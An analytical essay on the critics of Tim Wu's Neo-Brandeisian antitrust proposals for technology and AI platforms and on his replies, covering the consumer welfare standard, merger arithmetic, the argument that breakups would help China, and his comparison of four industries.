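# Criticisms of Tim Wu's anti-monopoly approach to technology and AI, and his replies

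## What Tim Wu proposes and how it departs from current antitrust law

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "net neutrality", the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. He argues that the United States should use antitrust law to break up or restrain its largest technology companies. Antitrust law prohibits collusion, anticompetitive mergers and unlawful ways of gaining or keeping monopoly power. Wu belongs to the Neo-Brandeisian movement, whose members want antitrust law to limit concentrated private power as well as high prices. The movement is named after Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who fought the railroad and banking combinations of the early twentieth century and later sat on the Supreme Court.

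### What the law forbids

The main US antitrust statutes are the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act and Federal Trade Commission Act, both of 1914. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers collusion and outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Read literally, those words would ban almost any business agreement, since even two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other. So the Supreme Court decided long ago that the act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Courts almost always condemn certain agreements, such as price-fixing among rivals, without a long inquiry into their effects.

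Mergers fall under the Clayton Act, which Congress strengthened in 1950. It bars a merger whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition", and the word "may" lets the government act before any harm has occurred.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it unlawful to "monopolize" a market. According to an FTC fact sheet, a company may still lawfully hold a monopoly, charge high prices and pursue a dominant position aggressively. It breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods, and courts look closely at whether the practice has a legitimate business justification. A firm that wins nine-tenths of a market with a better product therefore commits no offence, but it may well commit one if it holds that share by paying distributors to refuse its rivals' goods. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust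 Law* describes federal enforcers as likewise assuming that monopoly status matters only so far as the firm's actions affect competition.

When a firm loses an antitrust case, the court can impose a structural remedy, which changes what the firm owns through a forced sale or a breakup, or a conduct remedy, which restricts what the firm does. In the most famous structural remedy, the Supreme Court in 1911 upheld the division of Standard Oil into about 34 companies.

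### How consumer welfare became the test

The statutes do not define "unreasonable", so judges need a standard for deciding what is. For much of the twentieth century they used several at once, including a preference for small producers. In the 1950s Aaron Director, who taught antitrust at the University of Chicago, began to criticize this approach. He argued that a court that protects competitors may only be protecting inefficient firms from rivals that would charge less.

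His student Robert Bork turned the idea into a legal argument, claiming in a 1966 article that Congress passed the Sherman Act intending courts to pursue only consumer welfare. He expanded the case in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and a year later the Supreme Court quoted the book when it called the act a "consumer welfare prescription". In 2007 a bipartisan commission told Congress that courts, agencies and practitioners agreed on consumer welfare as the goal of antitrust, as Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, recounts in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited* (2020).

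Bork's reading of the historical record has few defenders. In *The Curse of Bigness* (2018), Wu quotes the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp as finding no statement in the legislative history that comes close to Bork's conclusion. Hovenkamp's agreement on this point carries some weight because he is a critic of the Neo-Brandeisians.

The phrase "consumer welfare" also has two meanings. Most people who use it today mean the welfare of buyers. On that reading, antitrust should condemn conduct only when it harms consumers through higher prices, lower output, worse quality or less innovation. Bork meant the combined gains of buyers and sellers, which economists call total surplus. Hovenkamp, in *Is Antitrust's Consumer Welfare Principle Imperiled?* (2019), illustrates the difference with a merger that costs buyers $1,000 in higher prices and saves the firms $1,200 in production costs. Bork's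 test would approve this merger because the savings exceed the harm to buyers, while a test that counts only buyers' welfare would block it.

The mechanics come from a 1968 article by the economist Oliver Williamson. Suppose a merger raises the price from P₁ to P₂, cuts the quantity sold from Q₁ to Q₂ and lowers the cost of each unit from C₁ to C₂. If price equalled cost beforehand, total surplus rises whenever

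(C₁ − C₂) × Q₂ > ½ × (P₂ − P₁) × (Q₁ − Q₂).

The left side is the saving on the units the firms still make. The right side is the value lost on sales that no longer happen. In an invented example, 100 units sell at their cost of $10 before the merger, and 80 units sell at $12 and cost $9.50 after it. The firms save $40 in production and the lost sales reduce surplus by $20, so total surplus rises by $20. Buyers pay an extra $160 on the units they still purchase and also lose the $20. The $160 cancels out in Bork's sum because the sellers receive it.

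This makes the total surplus test very lenient toward mergers. Williamson calculated that, on typical assumptions about demand, a cost saving of 4 per cent is enough to offset a price rise of 20 per cent. Hovenkamp objects that the model starts from a perfectly competitive market. Where firms already charge well above cost, each lost sale destroys more value, so a merger needs a larger cost saving to offset the same price rise.

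Still, Hovenkamp thinks that few cases have depended on which version of the consumer welfare standard the court used. Bork's treatment of evidence had more effect. He held that courts should assume that most business practices save money, and he doubted that much besides price-fixing did harm. Wu overlooks the distinction and describes Bork's doctrine as the view that antitrust exists only to lower consumer prices, which is closer to the standard's later meaning than to Bork's own. This matters because some of the leniency that Wu blames on the standard came from Bork's assumptions about efficiency, which a court could drop while keeping the standard.

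### The programme of *The Curse of Bigness*

Wu's deeper complaint is that a test based on prices leaves out power. In his account, economic power becomes political power after mergers reduce an industry to a few large firms. A few firms can coordinate more easily than many, and they have a strong incentive to spend money on politics to obtain tax cuts, subsidies or rules that keep newcomers out. They also gain a bargaining advantage over their workers. Wu told ProMarket, a University of Chicago blog on competition, that antitrust is at bottom "a kind of constitutional check on private power".

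Wu also points to Nazi Germany, where monopolists, including the chemical combine I.G. Farben, backed the regime in the 1930s. Supporters of the 1950 merger law in Congress cited what concentration had done abroad. This argument is weaker than his claim about lobbying, which does not depend on it. In *Tim Wu's Morality Play* (2018), a review of the book for the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, Alec Stapp wrote that Wu's sources for the argument could not survive basic scrutiny. Wu conceded to ProMarket that nobody fully understands what causes fascist uprisings, but said he had "a strong instinct" that the origins are economic.

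Wu's list of reforms begins with merger review. He writes that Congress told courts to stop mergers that may lessen competition, but in practice the government must show that prices will rise, and each case becomes a contest between hired economists. His example is the case over the 2018 merger of AT&T and Time Warner, where the deciding question was whether cable customers might pay an extra 45 cents a month. He would set a stricter standard for mergers worth more than $6 billion and open the review process to public comment.

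Wu also raises the possibility of a flat ban on mergers that would leave an industry with fewer than four major firms. In an industry with four, any merger between two of them would be automatically illegal, whatever savings the companies promised. Critics have treated this ban as central to his programme, and Stapp presents it as a recommendation, but Wu describes it only as something "we might also consider".

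Wu is firmer on remedies, where he prefers breakups to consent decrees. American and European agencies usually settle cases through these decrees, in which a firm accepts court-supervised conditions on its behaviour. Wu objects that the government's best lawyers negotiate the decree and then hand it to a thinly staffed office, which has to monitor the company for years. He argues that a breakup needs no such monitoring because the separated companies have their own reasons to compete. His chief candidate was Facebook, which he wanted to separate from Instagram and WhatsApp, two rivals it had bought. *Tim Wu Explains How Big Tech is Crippling Democracy* (Lee, 2019) reports that he counted 67 unchallenged acquisitions by Facebook, 91 by Amazon and 214 by Google, though a few of Google's were subject to conditions. However, he offers little evidence that a split would have a low social cost.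 He says that he finds it hard to see what the cost would be, and that Facebook should bear the burden of showing one.

Wu wants the government to resume routinely bringing large monopoly cases. When he wrote, the last major breakup was of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s, and the last big suit seeking one was against Microsoft in the 1990s. He says the AT&T breakup helped produce modems, home computing and the internet boom, and that government pressure on IBM helped create an independent software industry.

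None of this requires much new law, because prosecutors can already file the suits and courts can already order breakups. Wu's proposal for "market investigations" would go further. It is modelled on a British inquiry, begun in 2007, that led to the end of common ownership of Heathrow, Gatwick, Stansted and four other airports. The FTC could examine any industry that the same firm or firms had dominated for at least ten years. If it found no good justification for the industry's structure, it could impose a remedy, subject to court review. Wu recommends these investigations for old monopolies that are "not particularly abusive". Such firms are safe under Section 2, so this is probably his sharpest break with the current rule that size alone is not an offence.

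He would also replace the consumer welfare standard with a protection of competition standard, under which the test is whether conduct promotes or suppresses competition.

### From the White House to *The Age of Extraction*

Wu soon had a chance to act on these views as special assistant to the president for technology and competition policy, a post his curriculum vitae (2025) lists from 2021 to 2023. David McCabe of the *New York Times* reports that he helped write President Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition. The order directed more than a dozen agencies to pursue 72 initiatives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Revokes Biden Order Targeting Corporate Consolidation* (2025). President Trump revoked it in August 2025 with *Executive Order 14337*.

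Three months later Wu published *The Age of Extraction*, which turns from bigness in general to platforms, the services that businesses and users depend on to reach each other, such as marketplaces, search engines and operating systems. He argues that platforms pass through two stages. At first they attract sellers and users with generous terms. Once everyone has joined, nobody can easily leave, because sellers need the buyers and buyers want the widest choice of sellers, so the owner can take more from both. Wu calls this extraction. In *How Corporations Trap Us Inside 'Convenience Cocoons'* (Cox, 2025), he defines it as the power to obtain more money and value than people would willingly give up in a competitive market.

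Amazon is Wu's main example. Kainoa Lowman, who reviewed the book for the *Washington Monthly*, reports that Amazon's fees took about 19 per cent of a seller's revenue in 2014 and more than 50 per cent on average by 2023. By 2024 sellers were also spending over $56 billion a year to have their products appear prominently in search results. Social media platforms instead collect data and attention, which they resell to advertisers, as Turner Lee and Wu (2025) discuss in a Brookings Institution podcast. Wu regards all of this as the same kind of transfer.

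Wu then links the economics to politics in five steps: monopoly, extraction, mass resentment, the failure of democratic government and the rise of a strongman. Lowman, who is broadly sympathetic, objects that Wu relies too much on the single example of Amazon and gives thin support for the five steps, especially the early link from monopoly to inequality. The economic argument can stand without the political one, but Wu needs more than one company to show that extraction defines a whole age. From the left, Eby (2026), in *Is Antitrust Enough?*, disputes Wu's claim that the turn to extraction came around 2013, when Google bought the mapping company Waze. Eby replies that investors had demanded monopoly profits from these firms since their first funding rounds.

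The remedies in the new book start with antitrust enforcement and then go well beyond it:

- Neutrality rules would stop a dominant platform from favouring its own products or picking winners among its sellers.
- Caps would limit the share that a platform may take, much as European law caps the fees on card payments.
- Line-of-business limits would keep a platform out of neighbouring markets, including AI.
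- Countervailing power would let weaker parties bargain together. Wu supports this for news publishers, though competitors who negotiate jointly would normally risk a collusion claim and so would need an exemption.

Kim (2026), in a review for the *International Journal of Communication*, writes that Wu also wants alternatives to the existing platforms. According to Kim, Wu thinks it is too early to call those platforms natural monopolies, which are firms that can serve a whole market more cheaply than two or more competitors could.

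This list is in some tension with the earlier book. In 2018 Wu preferred breakups because supervision exhausts the agencies, yet neutrality rules and fee caps need a regulator for as long as they last. The two positions are compatible, because he has long held that a monopoly that is not going away should at least face rules. But he has not worked out the harder details. When asked about Amazon's fees, he wondered whether to set its prices or tie them to those of other platforms, then said, "I don't know what we do."

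His critics raise three main objections. The first is that large firms produce more cheaply, pay better and invest more in research, so attacking size would leave consumers and workers poorer. The second is that if the United States weakens its leading technology companies, Chinese ones may take their place, a danger that even Eby raises. The 2021 order, as printed in the Federal Register, had already rejected the idea that foreign monopolies justify tolerating domestic ones. The third is that AI is a contestable market, meaning that new firms can enter easily enough for the threat of entry to restrain existing ones, and that challengers are providing the restraint Wu wants from the courts.

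## 2018 to 2020: antitrust scholars defend consumer welfare and large firms

The first of these objections, that an attack on size would leave consumers and workers poorer, grew out of a dispute about what judges should ask in antitrust cases. In April 2018, before *The Curse of Bigness* appeared, Wu published the essay "After Consumer Welfare, Now What?" in *Hipster Antitrust* (2018), a themed issue of Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle*. "Hipster antitrust" was a teasing name for the Neo-Brandeisian movement. Facebook, which Wu would soon propose to break up, sponsored the issue, and the publisher said it had taken steps to invite a balance of views. Wu wanted to answer Douglas Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, who held that courts chose freely among conflicting values before they settled on consumer welfare, and that this made their rulings hard to predict.

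### Wu's two complaints and his test

Wu's first complaint is that the consumer welfare standard draws attention toward prices. A court can in theory count any harm to consumers, but higher prices are the easiest to prove, so enforcers favour price-fixing cases and mergers with clear price effects. They neglect harms that unfold slowly, such as when a newcomer never enters the market or an industry stops innovating.

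The second complaint is about who decides, because "welfare" is so abstract that only economists can argue about it credibly. Wu thinks they never delivered the certainty they promised. He writes that economics "does not yield answers, but arguments".

Under Wu's protection of competition standard, judges would instead ask whether a firm simply competed or whether its conduct was "meant to" stifle or destroy competition. He adapted this question from a 1918 opinion by Brandeis. Wu compares the judge to a referee in American football, who penalizes fouls and is not asked to maximize "fan welfare", which nobody could measure.

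He gives enforcers five questions, which he hopes will also shape what judges ask. Suppose a company that has long dominated the market for hearing aids pays clinics to refuse a newcomer's cheaper model. A judge would first ask who is complaining (a challenger with a cheaper product) and second, who is accused (an old incumbent with enough market power to affect competition). Third, the judge would ask what the company did. It paid clinics to turn a rival away rather than offering a better hearing aid, though it could try to justify the payments at this point. Fourth, the judge would look for evidence that the payments shut the newcomer out or raised its costs. Higher prices for patients would count as evidence, but the newcomer would not have to prove them. The fifth question is whether the conduct affects non-economic values, especially political ones, for instance by preserving an oligopoly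 with influence in government.

Wu's wording leaves unclear whether a firm's purpose matters. His phrase "meant to" suggests that it does, whereas Brandeis asked whether a restraint "may suppress" competition, which is a question about effects. The difference would decide a case in which a firm signs an exclusive contract only to save money and happens to shut out a rival. Wu said the essay was not his final word. Later that year, in *The "Protection of the Competitive Process" Standard*, Wu (2018) asked instead whether conduct deviates from the competitive process enough to be unlawful. That wording drops the reference to purpose, but it leaves judges to decide, case by case, how much deviation is enough.

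### Whether the existing standard already covers these harms

Three months later, the publisher of the *Chronicle* ran a direct reply in a separate column. Melamed and Petit (2018), in *Before "After Consumer Welfare"*, argue that Wu misdescribes the law. On their account, judges already act as referees, and no court asks whether a firm has maximized consumer welfare. A plaintiff normally has to show that the firm did something other than compete on the merits and has more market power as a result. Consumer welfare helps judges decide which conduct to prohibit and keeps political aims out of that decision.

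Melamed and Petit cite cases that were decided on grounds other than price. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against a ski company in Aspen that had stopped offering a joint ticket with a smaller rival, and it relied heavily on evidence that skiers valued the wider choice of slopes. In 2001 an appeals court condemned Microsoft for practices that threatened to keep new software firms out and slow innovation. Melamed and Petit accept that lawyers look for price effects because price data are easy to find, and that antitrust cases are hard to win. But they attribute the difficulty of winning to a belief among judges that punishing innocent conduct does more damage than excusing harmful conduct, because markets tend to correct the second mistake. Judges could abandon that belief and keep consumer welfare as the goal.

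This is logically right, and it matches the earlier point that much of the law's leniency came from Bork's assumptions about efficiency. But Wu's complaint was about practice, and the record since his essay partly supports him. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court considered the terms that the card company imposed on merchants. According to Melamed's *Antitrust Law and Its Critics* (2020), the majority held that courts cannot infer harm to competition from such terms without proof of reduced output or of prices above the competitive level. The holding is close to the fixation on price that Wu described.

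In his 2020 article, which again names Wu, Melamed concedes much more. He writes that courts have often set "almost impossibly high burdens of proof" and that there are signs of too little enforcement, especially against mergers. When a dominant firm buys a small company that might have grown into a rival, the government has to prove that harm is likely, years before anyone could know. Melamed suggests that the law could presume such purchases unlawful if the small company had a realistic chance of becoming a threat, and require the buyer to prove otherwise. Melamed, Wu's most direct critic, thus came to share much of his diagnosis but still rejected his explanation of the cause.

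Germany's experience suggests that legislators can fix some of these problems without Wu's test. Andreas Mundt, head of the German competition authority, told Competition Policy International in the same 2018 issue that a 2017 amendment lets his office treat a free service as a market and directs it to consider access to data. His office can also review the purchase of a start-up with hardly any revenue if the price exceeds €400 million. Mundt added that competition law also keeps too much power from gathering in a few hands, so Germany is not a pure case of the consumer welfare standard.

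Melamed and Petit read Wu uncharitably on one point. They say he would drop the requirement to show increased market power, and they warn that every bundle of goods could then invite a lawsuit, even a McDonald's Happy Meal. But Wu's second question is whether the accused firm has enough market power to affect competition, which would rule out a suit over the Happy Meal. He does drop the need to prove that the conduct *increased* that power. This would make exclusion cases easier to win, and it is probably the largest practical difference between his test and the current one.

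Petit has since restated the defence with a new co-author in *The Superiority of the Consumer Welfare Standard* (Petit and Radic, 2024).

### Whether judges could apply Wu's test

Four of Wu's five questions are familiar to any antitrust lawyer, but the fifth, which concerns political values, is a problem. Melamed and Petit point out that he neither names the values he has in mind nor explains how to weigh them. This is an odd omission, because his essay is meant to show that his standard is no vaguer than the old one.

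Sokol (2020), in *Antitrust's "Curse of Bigness" Problem*, a review of Wu's book, makes the same point in legal terms, asking what the rule is, who bears the burden of proof, and what the court may presume. Wu gives no detailed answer. Another review of the book, in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, gives the example of two coal producers whose merger would make them more efficient, so they would dig more coal and pollute the air. Under the consumer welfare standard, the judge considers only efficiency and leaves pollution to Congress and the environmental regulator. According to the review, Wu would leave both to the judge. Wu asks for less than that in his essay, since its fifth question stresses political values, but he doesn't explain how much weight a judge should give a political harm against cheaper coal.

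Other critics used history to challenge the movement as a whole. In *Requiem for a Paradox* (2019), Wright, Dorsey and colleagues argued that judges had already tried an antitrust law with many goals and that it had failed. In 1897 the Supreme Court spoke of protecting "small dealers and worthy men" even where that kept prices up. In the 1962 *Brown Shoe* case it accepted "occasional higher costs and prices" to preserve small local businesses. Four years later, in *Von's Grocery*, it blocked a merger of two grocery chains with a combined market share of about 7.5 per cent. Justice Potter Stewart complained in dissent that the only consistency he could find in merger cases was that "the Government always wins".

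This record is better evidence that the law was harsh than that it was unpredictable, since companies can predict the outcome if the government always wins. The Justice Department's 1968 merger guidelines were also precise. In a concentrated industry, the department would challenge a merger between two firms that each had 4 per cent of the market. The criticism of unpredictability applies better to other parts of the old law. Wright and colleagues note that the legality of a restriction on a dealer could depend on whether the manufacturer had formally transferred ownership of the goods, which had no bearing on competition.

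Wu rejects the charge that his test would bring back *Brown Shoe* and protect weak firms, which he says shows "a lack of faith in the competitive process". He argues that if the law removes barriers, firms with better and cheaper goods will win, and the weak firm that loses its protection will often be the incumbent. This is a good answer for the first four questions. But Wu also writes that Congress may protect any class of firms it likes, and he praises the judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1945 that Congress wanted to preserve small units "in spite of possible cost". A judge guided by that passage could well decide *Brown Shoe* the same way again.

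Both camps also appeal to economic growth. Sokol argues that the economy declined under the old antitrust law and improved after courts relaxed it. His own figures show average growth of 4.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, when the law was strictest, against 3.46 per cent from 1983 to 2006. He attributes the early boom to the weakness of other countries after the war. *The Chicago School, the Post-Chicago School, and the New Brandeisian School* (Glick and Bush, 2023), which sides with Wu's movement, instead associates the consumer welfare era with worse economic performance. Too much else changed over those decades to infer the effect of antitrust law from growth figures.

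Sokol has stronger evidence that economics can give answers. After losing a run of hospital merger cases, the FTC studied completed mergers and found that the usual method of defining a hospital's market made it too large. Using better methods, the agency won a case against a completed merger in 2007, and it has won far more often since. This counts against Wu's second complaint, although the better methods came only after the agency had lost the earlier cases.

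In the *Chronicle* issue that carried Wu's essay, Elyse Dorsey, Jan Rybnicek and Joshua Wright argued against the movement that the broader discretion of a looser standard would tempt companies to use antitrust law against their competitors. Sokol directed the same argument at Wu himself, quoting his earlier book *The Master Switch*, in which Wu called the state "an inferior arbiter of what is good for the information industries". Wu's essay proposes no safeguard against this kind of lobbying.

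Lina Khan, an ally who was then also at Columbia Law School, defended Wu in *The End of Antitrust History Revisited*. She says that he wrote his book for the general public because antitrust will not change without political pressure, and that critics who judge it only as scholarship miss this. Her defence works for the book's tone but not for the 2018 essay, which has the same gaps even though Wu wrote it for antitrust lawyers. Khan's more useful contribution is her proposal that an agency write rules, alongside case law or largely in place of it. Companies would then know in advance what they may do, but lobbyists would have more reason to target the agency.

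Wu (2020) told the leaders of a House antitrust inquiry that Congress passes broad statutes, courts gradually narrow them, and Congress then has to act again, which it had last done in 1950. Sokol describes much the same pattern with approval, citing the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, which Congress passed to protect small shops from the buying power of chains and which judges later reinterpreted to fit economic analysis. After Wu had gone to the White House, Ginsburg (2023) still objected, in *Wither the Consumer Welfare Standard?*, that the 2021 executive order never said what earlier administrations had missed.

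### A merger from four firms to three

A hypothetical merger illustrates the disagreement about efficiency. Four firms sell a product at $10 a unit. Two of them, which together sell 100 units and spend $8 to make each one, want to merge. After merging, they would charge $10.50, sell 95 units and spend $7 to make each one.

Buyers pay $47.50 more for the 95 units they still buy. If demand is a straight line, they also lose $1.25 on the five units they no longer buy, for a total loss of $48.75. The firms' profit rises by $132.50, from $200 to $332.50, so total surplus rises by $83.75.

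In a second case, the firms pass on part of the saving and cut the price to $9.50, so sales rise to 105. In a third, the firms save nothing but raise the price anyway. The table shows all three cases, along with the ban Wu has floated on mergers that leave fewer than four major firms.

| | Price $10.50, cost $7 | Price $9.50, cost $7 | Price $10.50, cost $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | −$48.75 | +$51.25 | −$48.75 |
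| Sellers | +$132.50 | +$62.50 | +$37.50 |
| Total | +$83.75 | +$113.75 | −$11.25 |
| Buyers-only test | Block | Allow | Block |
| Total-surplus test | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Four-firm rule | Block | Block | Block |

In the first case, Wu agrees with the modern consumer welfare standard and disagrees with Bork. The second case isolates the dispute about scale, because Wu's four-firm rule would block the merger even though everyone who buys or sells the product gains. His referee test may not block it, since two firms that merge to cut costs have committed no obvious foul. The four-firm rule therefore needs a separate justification. Wu's is partly political, that a few firms can coordinate and lobby more easily. Anyone who accepts the rule has to think its benefits are worth $113.75 in this case.

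There is also a purely economic justification. A judge has to decide before the merger, without knowing whether the second or the third case will follow. With these numbers, a judge who counts only buyers should approve the merger if the chance of the second case is above about 49 per cent. For a judge who counts total surplus, the threshold is only 9 per cent. The decision therefore depends heavily on how often the promised savings appear, and Melamed cites studies finding that mergers rarely achieve the efficiencies their backers expect. If so, a judge who counts only buyers should start out sceptical of such mergers. This still does not justify a flat ban, because a presumption against them would stop most of the bad ones and let the firms in the second case prove their savings.

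Glick and Bush would reject the whole table. Its figures measure surplus, the gap between what people would pay for something and what they do pay, and they argue that modern welfare economics abandoned this measure long ago. In one of their examples, a lower price for cigarettes raises consumer surplus because people smoke more, but it probably does not make them better off. This is a serious criticism of surplus as a measure of well-being, but it helps Wu less than they suggest, because a judge who rejected the table would still need some way to compare a lower price with the loss of an independent firm.

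### How much size is worth

Critics who stress efficiency also cite evidence from real companies. Stapp's review of Wu's book cites research by Robert Atkinson and Michael Lind showing that large American firms pay more than small ones, offer better benefits, lay off fewer workers and invest more in research and training. City Journal makes the same point about pay and health insurance. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks small businesses are better for workers. It is less relevant to Wu's proposals, because it compares large firms with small ones, and the firms in an industry with four major competitors can all be very large. To refute the four-firm rule, critics would need to show that economies of scale continue until an industry has room for only three firms.

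City Journal's review points to telephone networks, which cost so much to build that the market will probably always have few companies. But it also applauds the government for stopping AT&T from buying T-Mobile, which would have cut the number of national mobile carriers from four to three. In that case, enforcers working under the consumer welfare standard reached the result that Wu's rule would have required.

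Stapp's criticism of how Wu counts firms is stronger. Two companies sell over 70 per cent of American beer, but the country has more than 6,000 breweries. Amazon had 49 per cent of online retail and 5 per cent of all retail. The beer example is weaker than it looks, because the two leaders still have most of the sales despite thousands of small brewers. The Amazon example shows a basic problem with the four-firm rule, Wu's simplest. Before a court can count the major firms in an industry, it has to decide where the industry ends. Both sides will hire economists to argue about that, which would bring back some of the expert disputes Wu wants to avoid.

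Finally, Stapp argues that dominance in technology does not last. AT&T led in telephones, IBM in mainframe computers and Microsoft on the desktop, and each lost its importance when the technology changed, without a rival beating it in its own market. The large technology companies also spend heavily on research, which does not suggest complacency. But the government brought antitrust cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft, and Wu credits the pressure on the first two with opening the way for the industries that followed. AOL and Yahoo, which are also on Stapp's list, declined without a government monopoly suit.

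## 2018 to 2026: would breaking up US technology firms help China?

The old cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft also bear on the second objection to Wu, that weakening American technology companies would help Chinese ones. In April 2018, a news photographer photographed a page of the notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had taken to a Senate hearing about a data leak. If a senator raised a breakup, he was to call American technology companies a "key asset" and warn that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies", Quartz reported in *Zuckerberg's talking points*. The New York Times reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing* that he never needed the line.

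In May 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, argued that breaking up US technology firms could help their Chinese rivals. She told CNBC that Americans also worry about the power of Chinese companies, and "those companies are not going to be broken up" (*Facebook breakup could boost China rivals*). Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, made the same argument within days, as the Open Markets Institute noted with disapproval in *Why Monopolies Abroad Don't Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019).

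The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington policy institute, developed the talking point into a full argument in May 2024. *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* first argues that the federal debt rules out subsidies on the Chinese scale, so company profits will have to pay for most of the research. In 2021 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple together spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined.

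ITIF also cites earlier antitrust actions against US firms. In its account, the Justice Department pressed AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, to license the transistor cheaply, which benefited firms including Siemens and Ericsson. Lucent, the successor to AT&T's equipment maker Western Electric, failed partly because of a long run of antitrust actions. The 1984 breakup of AT&T led to the decline of Bell Labs and let foreign companies dominate telephone equipment. IBM became timid when it faced its own breakup suit.

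ITIF's *Why Is the FTC Working With Temu While China Advances in AI?* (February 2025) says that Beijing encourages or forces companies to merge so that they can win markets abroad. It says the crackdown on the e-commerce group Alibaba was consistent with this policy, because the founder was punished for defying the Communist Party's leaders. Rosenberg (2025), in *Industrial Policy and Antitrust*, calls the American cases against large technology firms "negative industrial policy". By March 2026 ITIF (2026) was making a similar complaint about Europe, where it counted more than 60 cases, mostly against large American firms.

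ITIF's argument depends on the separated parts of a company spending less on research than the whole, but the research figures show only who pays for research now. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, in 2017, but OpenAI pushed harder to bring it to market. ITIF reads this as proof that large and small firms thrive together, but it also fits Wu's view that incumbents are slow to exploit inventions that outsiders would seize on.

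ITIF also says that investors back risky start-ups partly because a large company may buy them, so strict enforcement would deter investment. *The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) offers some contrary evidence from the closure of government antitrust field offices. After the closures, enforcement fell, venture investors put less into start-ups, and the start-ups they backed applied for 12.5 to 17.2 per cent fewer patents. However, closing a field office is a far smaller change than breaking up Google.

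Facebook's own history is also a problem for Zuckerberg's argument, because its size did not keep out a Chinese rival. Facebook kept Instagram and WhatsApp, but Chinese-owned TikTok still won a significant share of the American market in the early 2020s, as *Revisiting Antitrust in the Age of Great-Powers Competition* (2025) recounts. A smaller Facebook might have done worse.

### Japan's protected champions

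Wu replied in December 2018 with a New York Times essay, *Don't Fall for Facebook's 'China Argument'*. He accused Facebook of asking to become a national champion, a domestic firm its government protects or favours to help it compete abroad. The United States had faced the same choice about whether to back a national champion in the 1970s, when Japan seemed about to overtake it in technology. NEC, backed by Japan's powerful trade ministry, was challenging IBM in mainframe computers.

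The US government nevertheless put IBM through a 13-year investigation and trial and split AT&T into eight pieces. Wu accepts that this weakened two of the country's strongest technology firms at a bad moment. But he credits the same pressure with the rise of American software, personal computers and online services, as he had in *The Curse of Bigness*. Japan kept promoting NEC's mainframes, bet on supercomputers and left its telephone monopoly, NTT, intact. It came late to software and personal computers and largely missed the internet boom.

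This comparison is better than it appears because both countries faced the same change in technology at the same time, but they differed in much besides antitrust. Wu later added Britain, which protected its computer maker ICL and didn't develop a thriving software industry either. He mentions Germany's telephone monopoly only in passing.

China is a hard case for Wu's argument because his later work lists the country's protection of its internet industry, which produced Baidu and Alibaba, among the "well-known success stories" of industrial policy. So protecting domestic firms does not always fail, and Wu doesn't explain why it failed in Japan but worked in China.

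One possible answer is that China shut out foreign firms but left room for competition at home. The electric car industry fits that description. ChinaTalk's *The Rise of China's Electric Vehicle Industry* describes the large state-owned carmakers as "basically stuck" and credits the breakthrough to private entrepreneurs with help from local governments. This supports Wu on the value of competition, but it also suggests that competition worked alongside heavy government aid, which ITIF believes the United States can no longer afford.

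### Four American industries

Wu developed the reply in *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, an undated draft that cites data from August 2025. He argues that antitrust law strengthens a country's industry in two ways. One is by forcing companies to compete, since those that cannot collude or merge have to keep improving or lose sales. Wu quotes George Romney, the head of the small carmaker American Motors, who warned in 1958 that companies, like boxing champions, go "soft and flabby" without worthy opponents. Imports can create the same pressure, but then foreign firms keep much of the profit.

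The other mechanism is removing bottlenecks. A company that controls something other firms depend on, such as a telephone network, has reason to hold back any related product that might threaten it. AT&T had a working answering machine by the 1930s but refused to sell one or let customers connect one. The market for such devices grew quickly in the 1970s, after the government intervened.

Wu also thinks antitrust is harder to corrupt than subsidies, because the government has to prove its case in court and no company lobbies to be sued, although he admits that companies do lobby for suits against their rivals. He thinks the government can help an industry while suing its leading company. In the 1970s, it funded internet research and bought IBM's computers while trying to break up AT&T and IBM.

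To test the idea, Wu compares four industries from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The Justice Department brought repeated cases against the leaders in computing and telecommunications. It treated the core business of the carmakers and aircraft makers far more gently. Government lawyers drafted a 104-page complaint that would have separated Chevrolet from General Motors (GM), but the department never filed it. In 1997 the FTC let Boeing buy McDonnell Douglas, which left one American maker of large airliners. Wu takes his growth rates from a study by the economist Dale Jorgenson and co-authors. The last column of the table shows those rates compounded over 47 years.

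| | Antitrust pressure | Growth per year, 1960–2007 | Output in 2007 as a multiple of 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and software | Heavy | about 20–35% | about 5,300 to 1.3 million |
| Telecom and IT services | Heavy | about 6–8% | about 15 to 37 |
| Whole economy | | 3.45% | 4.9 |
| Cars | Light | 2.4% | 3.0 |
| Aerospace | Light | 1.2% | 1.8 |

Wu writes that computing, telecommunications and related fields grew twice as fast as the economy. That roughly matches his telecom figure, but his computing figure is six to ten times the economy's rate. The computing figure is probably that high because statisticians count a more powerful computer as more output even if it costs the same. It therefore largely reflects improvements in chips, and no lawsuit could have made cars or jets improve that fast.

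Wu acknowledges that some of the technologies had more room to grow than others. He grants that the basics of aircraft design may have matured by the 1960s and that supersonic travel may face limits no competitor could remove. He asks whether antitrust pressure or "technological destiny" explains the difference, answers "both", and calls assessing causation "challenging and perhaps impossible". His evidence could hardly support a stronger claim, because he compares only four industries and knew their outcomes when he chose them.

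Wu says that antitrust cases tend to concentrate on industries with high growth and profits, because those are the ones with a monopoly worth defending. He counts this in favour of antitrust, since subsidies often go to declining industries. But he doesn't seem to notice that if enforcers pick fast-growing industries, those industries will show faster growth even when the lawsuits achieve nothing.

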